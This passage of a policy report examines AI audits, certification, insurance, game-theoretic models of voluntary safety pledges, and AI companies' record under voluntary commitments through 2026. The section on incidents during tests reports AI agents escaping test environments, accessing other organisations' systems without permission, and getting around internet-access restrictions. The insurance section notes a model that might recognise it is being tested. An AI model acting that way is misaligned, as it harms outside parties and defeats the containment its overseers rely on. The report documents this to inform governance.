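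An individual audit can become outdated even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change their behaviour. Writing a standard takes far longer. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and in January 2026 Autischer and colleagues still described its harmonised standards as incomplete.

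ISO/IEC 42001 avoids some of this because it contains few details that could become outdated. A requirement to set criteria for acceptable risk applies as well to next year's model as to today's. But the same vagueness allowed the developer to raise its limit from 5 to 15 per cent. A more specific standard would be stricter, but would need constant revision and give developers a target to overfit.

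### Deeper audits and certificates for outcomes

Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with these problems by giving auditors much more access. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a leading developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. This information can include a model's internals, records of its training, governance documents and interviews with staff.

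The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The first is the best current practice, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, where auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements, and cover risks across the whole company. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

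If certificates used this scale, a buyer could see how much the auditor had taken on trust. The scale also shows how much AI auditing needs to improve. Auditors at the first level have few ways to contradict a developer that withholds an unfavourable test, whereas a Gujarat auditor with a measuring instrument could contradict a factory that claimed to be clean.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes quickly, and auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal includes waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

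Much of the proposal relies on governments. It includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This organisation would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI and could benefit from demand for audits, but the auditor of auditors would also subject such organisations to more scrutiny.

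Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to focus on outcomes instead. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns verified real-world effects. They compare this to buying a car, where people rely on crash tests and accident records rather than the dealer's description of the factory. An independent certificate would combine a minimum standard of governance with evidence that the deployed system does more good than harm. A careful developer could also show it to customers without publishing every weakness.

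The argument works best for common and visible effects. If a hospital uses AI to schedule appointments, an assessor can compare waiting times and errors before and after. It works badly for rare disasters, because a system that might help someone start an epidemic will have a clean record until that happens. Assessors would also have to wait for outcomes before issuing a certificate, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one being assessed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves present certification as a complement to regulation.

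### Insurers and large customers as enforcers

Insurers might enforce AI standards if governments do not. Liability insurers pay when a policyholder harms third parties, so unlike ordinary customers, they have a financial interest in those third parties' safety. They can charge careless firms more or refuse to insure them.

Trout and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from 1894, when insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new hazards of electricity. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice data to develop better practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. They suggest that AI insurers could treat an audit against a good standard as a sign of lower risk, or even require one for cover, and could demand regular tests afterwards. Their report comes largely from people who work for insurers, brokers and an AI insurance company, so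 its optimism about the market warrants some caution, though it also describes the obstacles in detail.

Most insurance for AI agents is currently "silent", meaning that older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes happen to cover them. Insurers that don't price AI risk separately give policyholders no discount for reducing it. Some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, which makes the coverage clear but removes their financial interest in the policyholder's AI safety. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

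Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but AI changes too fast for those records to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues propose using performance test results instead. This would let insurers react faster, but if a model recognised that it was being tested, its owner could get a cheaper policy as a result. Losses could also hit many policyholders at once, because three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments.

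More fundamentally, insurers care about harm only as far as they have to pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $600,000 a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident, and that victims can collect only from the insurer. In the first two cases below, the accident would cause $100 million of damage, and the safeguard lowers its chance from 2 to 1 per cent. In the third, the accident would cause $10 billion of damage, and the safeguard lowers its chance from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent.

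| Invented figures, per year | Expected harm avoided | Expected claims avoided |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million accident, victims recover everything | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million accident, victims recover half | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $10 billion disaster, policy pays at most $1 billion | $5 million | $500,000 |

The safeguard is worth its cost to society in all three cases, but the insurer can offer a discount large enough to pay for it only in the first. In the second, the problem is weak liability law, so insurers can complement courts but cannot replace them. In the third, the policy's coverage limit is too low for the damage a disaster would cause. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, but they describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage that could cost the economy several trillion. They call for other arrangements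 for the most extreme risks, potentially including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, special liability rules and government support. They also ask governments to make companies disclose severe incidents, because insurers need the data.

Large customers could also enforce standards. A bank that spends millions on AI can demand an audit, test the model on its own work and write the results into its contract. It can act within weeks, while a legislature may take years.

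However, customers' threat to leave is weaker when only a few companies offer comparable models. A bank that relies on one developer's model in hundreds of programs may be slow to switch even after a bad audit. It will also mainly demand protection against its own losses. Hewlett-Packard's experience with its suppliers gives little reason for optimism about large customers' power.

Governments are an exception among large customers because they answer to the public as well as to their own budgets. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A government can do this without passing a general AI law, but a developer that does not want government business can ignore the requirement.

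## Formal models of AI developers under voluntary and enforced rules

An insurer or a large customer can reward a developer for being careful, but the reward may not be enough if the developer expects a careless rival to reach the market first. Several researchers have modeled AI safety using game theory, which studies situations where one party's best choice depends on what others do. Their models show what a voluntary rule needs in order to work, but they cannot show how AI companies actually behave, because the researchers chose most of the numbers for illustration.

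### A pledge between two rivals

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race among developers to be first in a valuable market. A developer that skips safety precautions works faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

In an example with two developers, the prize is 10,000. A careful developer needs 100 weeks to win it. A careless one works 1.5 times as fast and needs about 67, but half the time a disaster destroys its prize. Payoffs in the model are average gains over time. Two careful developers share 100 a week, so each gets 50. A careless developer with a careful rival wins 150 a week but loses it half the time, so it averages 75 and the rival gets nothing. If both are careless, each averages 37.5. These figures leave out the small costs and income along the way.

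Now suppose both developers pledge to take the precautions, and that a developer that breaks the pledge pays a penalty, also averaged per week.

| Developer A's weekly gain | No penalty | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pledge | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 75 | 45 | 35 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both break it | 37.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

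Without a penalty, each developer does better by breaking the pledge, whatever the other does. The pledge therefore changes nothing, and both get 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both kept it. Once the penalty reaches 25 (75 − 50), keeping the pledge is each side's best reply to a rival that keeps it. But with a penalty of 30, A would still break the pledge if it expected B to do so, because it would get 7.5 instead of 0. Keeping the pledge is the best reply to either choice only if the penalty is at least 37.5.

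Those thresholds are correct only if someone discovers every breach. If only one breach in four were discovered, the penalties would have to be 100 and 150. A penalty of 150 a week for 67 weeks is as large as the entire prize.

### Who signs, and who punishes

The full model also lets developers refuse to sign. The agreement takes effect only if both sides sign, and a developer that never signed faces no penalty for being careless. This gives five strategies, which are listed with informal names in the following table.

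| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful if both sign, otherwise careless; punishes cheats |
| Passive signatory | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
| Open racer | No | Always careless |
| Careful outsider | No | Always careful |

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. Open racers dominate when the risk of disaster is low, enforcers when it is intermediate, and careful outsiders when it is high. Enforcers succeed because they are careful only with other signatories. In the example above, an open racer that meets an enforcer gets 37.5, while two enforcers get 50 each, so refusing to sign leads to a lower payoff.

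The penalty in the model is a loss of speed. A punished cheat that becomes slower than its careful rival will probably lose the race. Punishing can also slow the punisher down, which tempts signatories to leave punishment to others. When punishment slows the enforcer much less than the cheat, the results are safer. When it slows both equally, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues also test a version in which an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes the cheats, and the results are similar.

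The paper presents voluntary commitments as an alternative to punishing all risk-taking, which in its model also deters developers from taking worthwhile risks. But only the decision to sign is voluntary. The paper suggests making signatories comply through legal contracts, which courts would have to enforce. Since the pledge achieves nothing in the model without a penalty, it complements enforcement rather than substituting for it.

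The model's results are also less reassuring when a disaster would harm others, because Han and colleagues judge what is best for the group by the developers' own payoffs. With a 20 per cent risk of disaster, two careless developers would average 60 each, more than the 50 they would get by being careful, so neither has a reason to sign the pledge. If a disaster also did 350 units of harm to outsiders on the same scale, the expected harm to them would be 70. The careless race would then be worth 120 − 70 = 50 to everyone together, and the careful race 100. The public would want the developers to sign, but the developers would still have no reason to, and a penalty for breaking the pledge would not help because nobody would have signed it.

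### How a weak safety floor can backfire

Companies can fail to hold each other to a plan even when they are partners rather than rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a formal model of a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make its system, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Either firm can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

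In the simplest version of the game, customers pay only for safety. For example, the finished product might earn 1 unit of revenue for each point of safety, split equally among the firms, while adding x points costs a firm x²/100 units.

| Rule | Points added by developer | Points added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
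| Floor of 40 for the specialist | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Floor of 60 for the specialist | 5 | 55 | 60 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Floors of 50 for the developer and 100 for the specialist | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Without a floor, each firm stops at 25 points, because another point would cost it more than the half-point of revenue it would bring in. The developer has a reason to contribute, because if it added nothing, the specialist would still add only 25 points and the developer would earn 12.5 instead of 18.75.

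A floor of 40 for the specialist removes that reason. The specialist must now reach 40 points whatever the developer does, and even if it has to add all 40 itself, it makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer can therefore earn 20 by adding nothing, which is more than the 18.75 it would earn by adding 25. It adds nothing, and safety falls to 40 from the 50 the firms would have reached without the floor.

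In this example, any floor between 37.5 and 50 points lowers safety. A floor below 37.5 has no effect, and one somewhat above 50 raises safety but leaves the specialist with little or no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each firm a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety, provided costs rise with the square of the safety added. They also find this effect in simulations where firms invest in both performance and safety. In one illustration with three specialists, a floor on the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three uses.

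"Weak" here means that the requirement is low, not that it is poorly enforced. The developer can stop contributing only because it is sure the specialist will obey the rule. If nobody enforced the floor of 40, both firms would go back to adding 25 points. The result is therefore a reason not to set a low standard for the wrong firm, but it does not show that unenforced standards reduce safety.

Floors for both firms work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Promises to add 50 points each would not have achieved this. Once the developer had added its 50, the specialist would earn 31.25 by stopping after 25 and only 25 by keeping its promise. The developer would expect to be left with 12.5, so it would not add 50 in the first place. Laufer and colleagues conclude that regulation can serve as a commitment device,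 and that this may be why some companies call for it.

A private contract might achieve the same result, since only two firms need to be bound, but they would need a reliable measure of safety and a court to enforce the contract. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides neither. Unlike the floors in the last row, a contract would also give the firms no reason to add safety that protects outsiders but earns no revenue.

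### Competition among the firms that use a model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain in more detail, with one provider of a language model and at least two competing firms that use it. The firms might be travel agencies with chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. The firms bear the costs of accidents, such as a damaged reputation or a regulator's penalty, while the provider benefits from safety only through the fees.

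Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers change agencies. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that when a firm lowers its costs, it gains 2.3 times as much as the industry does.

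The provider may spend too little on safety, because the firms keep part of the value that a safer model creates. Its spending tends to rise with the number of firms, because it can charge each of them for the same improvement. But if the provider charges for each unit of text processed, its safety spending can fall as the firms' products become more alike and competition intensifies. Competition also reduces the firms' profits, which limits what they gain from safety. Overall safety can therefore fall as competition increases.

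Some of this market incentive depends on the law. Suppose fines account for half of what a firm loses through accidents, the risk of an accident is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training data, and firms do the additional training themselves. Tsoy's formula then implies that firms would invest 29 per cent less in safety without the fines (1 − √0.5). The remaining incentive, the firm's reputation, works only for accidents that customers notice and care about.

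A minimum safety level does not backfire in Tsoy's model, as it can in Laufer and colleagues'. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms agree on their shares before the developer invests, so a developer that invests less keeps the same share. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fees after investing. If it has invested little, its customers must spend more to meet the minimum, so they will pay less for access.

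Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement of these rules, with a well-designed audit and large enough fines ensuring that everyone complies. The analysis can compare rules that firms obey, but it cannot show what a standard achieves when firms are free to ignore it. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm accidents do to consumers. Even under perfect enforcement, very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market or stop firms from using its model.

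### Markets for private regulators

A perfect audit of an AI developer would require skills that few governments have. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that private companies and non-profits supply them. In a regulatory market, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each developing its own methods for achieving that outcome. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later.

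The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to achieve outcomes set by the government. The government would test their results and could suspend or revoke their licences. Clark and Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI at the time, hoped that safety researchers would leave AI companies to found such regulators. A government might then have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

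This goes well beyond certification to a voluntary standard because companies could not opt out, the government would decide what counted as success, and private regulators could impose fines or revoke a company's licence to operate. Clark and Hadfield do not expect competition alone to prevent misconduct by the regulators. A regulator that sells its services to AI companies may help them cheat, much as competing forestry certifiers have an incentive to be lenient. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same objection to American state proposals for independent verification organisations, which developers would typically choose and pay. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government check results and punish bad regulators, but they acknowledge that regulation would still be only as good as the government's ability and willingness to do this.

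### How to pay an auditor

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay private regulators. They add a population of regulators, called auditors in the 2024 version, to Han and colleagues' race. An auditor can be thorough, which costs it 1 and lets it catch a careless company 60 per cent of the time, or it can be lax and catch nobody. Companies see how thorough their auditor is before deciding whether to take precautions. Any company an auditor catches has to slow down.

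The government cannot tell the two kinds of auditor apart in advance. It could pay a bounty for every careless company that an auditor catches. Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss a careless company, which Bova and colleagues call "Vigilant Incentives". The table below shows an auditor's profit under each scheme if the payment is 1.2.

| What companies do | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, lax auditor |
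|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take precautions only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A thorough auditor frightens companies into taking precautions, so it finds nothing to report and earns no bounty. It does better by becoming lax, and the companies then become careless again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a thorough auditor still has nobody to catch. Under Vigilant Incentives, auditors are paid for deterring carelessness and lose the payment if they become lax, so being thorough is worthwhile as long as the payment is greater than the extra cost of thoroughness.

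The first row shows a weakness of the vigilant scheme. If companies always take precautions, a lax auditor earns more than a thorough one because the government has no failures to discover. Auditors can therefore become lax, and some carelessness returns in the simulations.

The result depends on companies knowing how thorough their auditor is. If they could not tell, some companies with thorough auditors would be careless, and auditors would collect bounties more often. Paying auditors for accuracy, as in the Gujarat trial, avoids the problem with bounties because an auditor loses nothing by finding that a plant is clean.

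Vigilant Incentives also require a government that can force companies to hire an auditor and can discover, at least sometimes, what the auditor missed. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, describes auditors and government regulation as "complements rather than substitutes". It also simulates a government that inspects companies itself and detects violations as often as thorough auditors do. This government prevents carelessness better than private auditors, but it also punishes risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. Private auditors punish less of it, because they stop investing in thorough audits where these fail to deter companies.

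In the model by Bova et al., the value of auditing AI developers depends on whose losses are counted. The basic version counts only the gains a developer would lose in a disaster, so a developer that is four times as fast without precautions should skip them unless the risk of disaster exceeds 75 per cent (1 − 1/4). In an illustration about large language models, Bova et al. assume this fourfold speed gain and an average disaster risk of around 50 per cent, and conclude that auditing would mostly be overregulation. When they add large harms to the rest of society, auditing becomes much more valuable and overregulation stops being an important concern.

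Most of the simulations have 50 AI companies, and the benefits of paying auditors are weaker with 10. Clark and Hadfield also doubt that a market with only two or three AI companies could support several competing regulators. Three companies supply most of the models behind AI agents, so a government might find it hardest to create a market of competing regulators for the most advanced developers.

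## How AI companies have behaved under voluntary standards

In the simplest of these models, a pledge without a penalty changes nothing. Leading AI companies have been making such pledges since 2023, so there is now some evidence of their effects. The evidence is only observational, so nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved without the pledges, and most of it comes from what companies choose to publish. Ordinary laws against fraud and hacking also applied throughout, so enforcement was weak but not absent.

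### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they did.

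In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if its public documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. The scoring covered only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

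The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent) and Google (77 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. There was far more public evidence for some promises than for others.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
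| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Tests for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a clear market incentive to report what their models can do, as signalling theory predicts.

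Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none got all three points, so the other five earned at most 10 of the 48 points available, or 21 per cent.

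Even the lower figure may be a poor measure of how well companies protect their models. Companies have good reason to guard the weights, since a stolen model is a commercial loss, but describing their security measures could help a thief. Some of the 16 also develop hardly any models, so they have few weights to protect. The second-lowest score, 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse. A reward attracts reports only if people know about it, yet there was no public evidence that eight of the companies offered one.

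High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got most of these points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 per cent. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

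The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the highest scores, averaging 74 per cent compared with about 40 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already suited the commitments better, which would be another selection effect. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show that the commitments changed anything. To make that possible in future, Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months that makes clear what they would have done anyway.

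### Two indices over time

Repeated scores can at least show whether companies are improving. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read evidence on each company, gathered up to 3 June 2026, and grade each area from A to F; the published grades are averages of theirs. The table below compares these grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), on a scale where 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

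| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in the later one, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The leaders' scores hardly changed. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because of a change of 0.03, which is too small to mean much when experts choose their own weights and the list of indicators has changed. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than ten times as much.

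In the Future of Life Institute's summary of AI companies' grades, the companies scored best on sharing information and worst on "existential safety", which concerns their plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and six failed.

The Institute is not neutral. Its purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades also partly reflect how willing companies are to answer the Institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and these four companies ranked lowest. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify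 its models, said the index did not suit its way of developing them.

A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only transparency. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

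Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but stopped in 2025. Six companies that had been in the 2024 edition lost between 2 and 37 points. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

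The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits signalling theory, because business customers can ask detailed questions and buy from a competitor if the answers don't satisfy them. It could also mean that companies not competing to build the most powerful models have fewer secrets worth keeping. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can discourage the worst secrecy without raising the leading developers' scores much above average.

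On current harms, one of the six areas in the safety index, Anthropic gets a B− and xAI and Mistral fail. These grades are experts' judgements, not counts of the harm each company's models have done. A company's rank also depends heavily on what the researchers include. IBM, for example, satisfied only about half of the White House indicators but leads on transparency by a wide margin.

### Companies that rewrote their own rules

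Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a framework resembles a standard that the company writes, applies to itself and can change when it becomes inconvenient.

AI companies have weakened their voluntary standards in some ways and expanded them in others. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger thresholds. Yet these four companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union neared. The timing suggests that they did this because of the law, though they might have done it anyway as their models became more capable.

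The most prominent case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised not to continue development without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which centered on roadmaps for future safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

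There is a reasonable argument for making a promise to stop conditional on what rivals do. In the race between two developers, a careful developer with a careless rival gets nothing, and the public still gets the rival's product. A company might also break an unconditional promise under pressure, in which case an honest conditional promise is more useful to outsiders.

A promise to pause only when well ahead of competitors does not bind companies in a close race. Suppose three companies are within two months of each other and each promises to pause only if it is six months ahead. The promises would not require any of them to pause, however dangerous their models became. If one moved a year ahead, its promise would take effect, but a pause would then do little to hurt its competitive position.

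The Institute's experts want Anthropic to reverse what they call a "walk-back", and they describe the changes across the industry as moving the goalposts. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that companies used to promise to release new systems only with suitable safety measures and now plan to release them even if this is demonstrably unsafe. Russell's description goes further than a conditional pause, since a company can continue its research and still withhold a product.

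Oddly, the experts' grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition to a B− in the summer, the highest of any company. They credit the framework for being comparatively detailed and promising outside audits. Anthropic seems to have strengthened its commitments to disclosure and outside checks while weakening its commitments to act on a bad result.

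The remaining rules often leave the final decision to the people who want to launch the product. The Institute's experts recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without senior executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. An auditor can hardly show that a company has crossed a qualitative threshold, and the experts want several companies to replace theirs with measurable ones.

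### Incidents during tests

In 2026, several companies' AI agents accessed outside systems without permission during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

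All three companies had published safety frameworks, and they came first, second and fourth in the July index. The people at risk were outsiders who had not bought or agreed to anything, and theory expects voluntary standards to be weakest at preventing this kind of harm. The incidents show that a relatively good framework does not guarantee that a company can contain its own tests. But they are not evidence that companies with better frameworks are more dangerous, because Anthropic and OpenAI test their models more thoroughly than most, which creates more opportunities for something to go wrong, and a company with poor monitoring may never notice an incident.

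Anthropic had announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate covers the company's management system, not its models' behaviour, so the incidents do not prove that the auditor made a mistake, but they show that an outsider could safely infer little about this risk from the certificate. To find out whether certification makes such incidents rarer, researchers would need to compare certified and uncertified developers that run similar tests and report them in equal detail.

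### Restricted releases and pauses

Companies have also held back products when no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to release Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, only to a handful of trusted organisations, because it was good at exposing security weaknesses. The American government later enforced its own restriction. It blocked the company from releasing Mythos to foreigners on 12 June, on national security grounds, and lifted the ban on 30 June, NDTV reports.

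OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for two weeks in August the company paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

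These decisions deserve more weight than published promises because a company that shelves a finished model gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up. This behaviour does not fit the simplest account of a race, in which developers who face no penalty always cut corners.

Han and colleagues' slightly richer model fits the pauses better. In their simulations, developers take precautions without any agreement when the risk to themselves is high enough. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's computers can be sued, and can lose customers and the trust of its own staff. American chemical firms behaved similarly under Responsible Care, which seems to have reduced accidents but not routine pollution. The pauses are therefore good evidence that AI companies will act on dangers that have already embarrassed them, but weaker evidence that they will act on dangers that have not yet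 appeared or that would harm almost only others.

In each of these cases the immediate reason was an incident or a test result, not a legal deadline. The threat of new federal law was probably not decisive either, since President Trump openly opposed restrictions on AI. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI began in September, after the company's first pause, so it cannot have caused that pause, though the company might have expected similar scrutiny. Existing law is harder to rule out as a motive. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was already investigating AI companies when OpenAI disclosed its July incident. Unauthorised access to computers can also be illegal even in a country without an AI law.

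The companies also made new promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. An evaluator inside the company could see much that a yearly auditor misses. But a company could also take this step alone most easily, because evaluators slow a developer down much less than a pause does. The other two steps require someone to hold competitors to them.

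### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The accord asks for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from accessing systems in unintended ways.
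- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force for now, and it leaves open whether governments should later turn these measures into law. The president called it "morally binding" and, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), also described it as corporate "self-policing". In June he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to scrutinize advanced models before release, and the firm sees the accord as a move in the opposite direction.

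The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. It concentrates on companies that train and deploy advanced models, whereas the earlier commitments applied the same terms to very different businesses. It also includes an outside check, which the earlier commitments had only for testing. But Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and let the public verify it, and the accord does neither in detail. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

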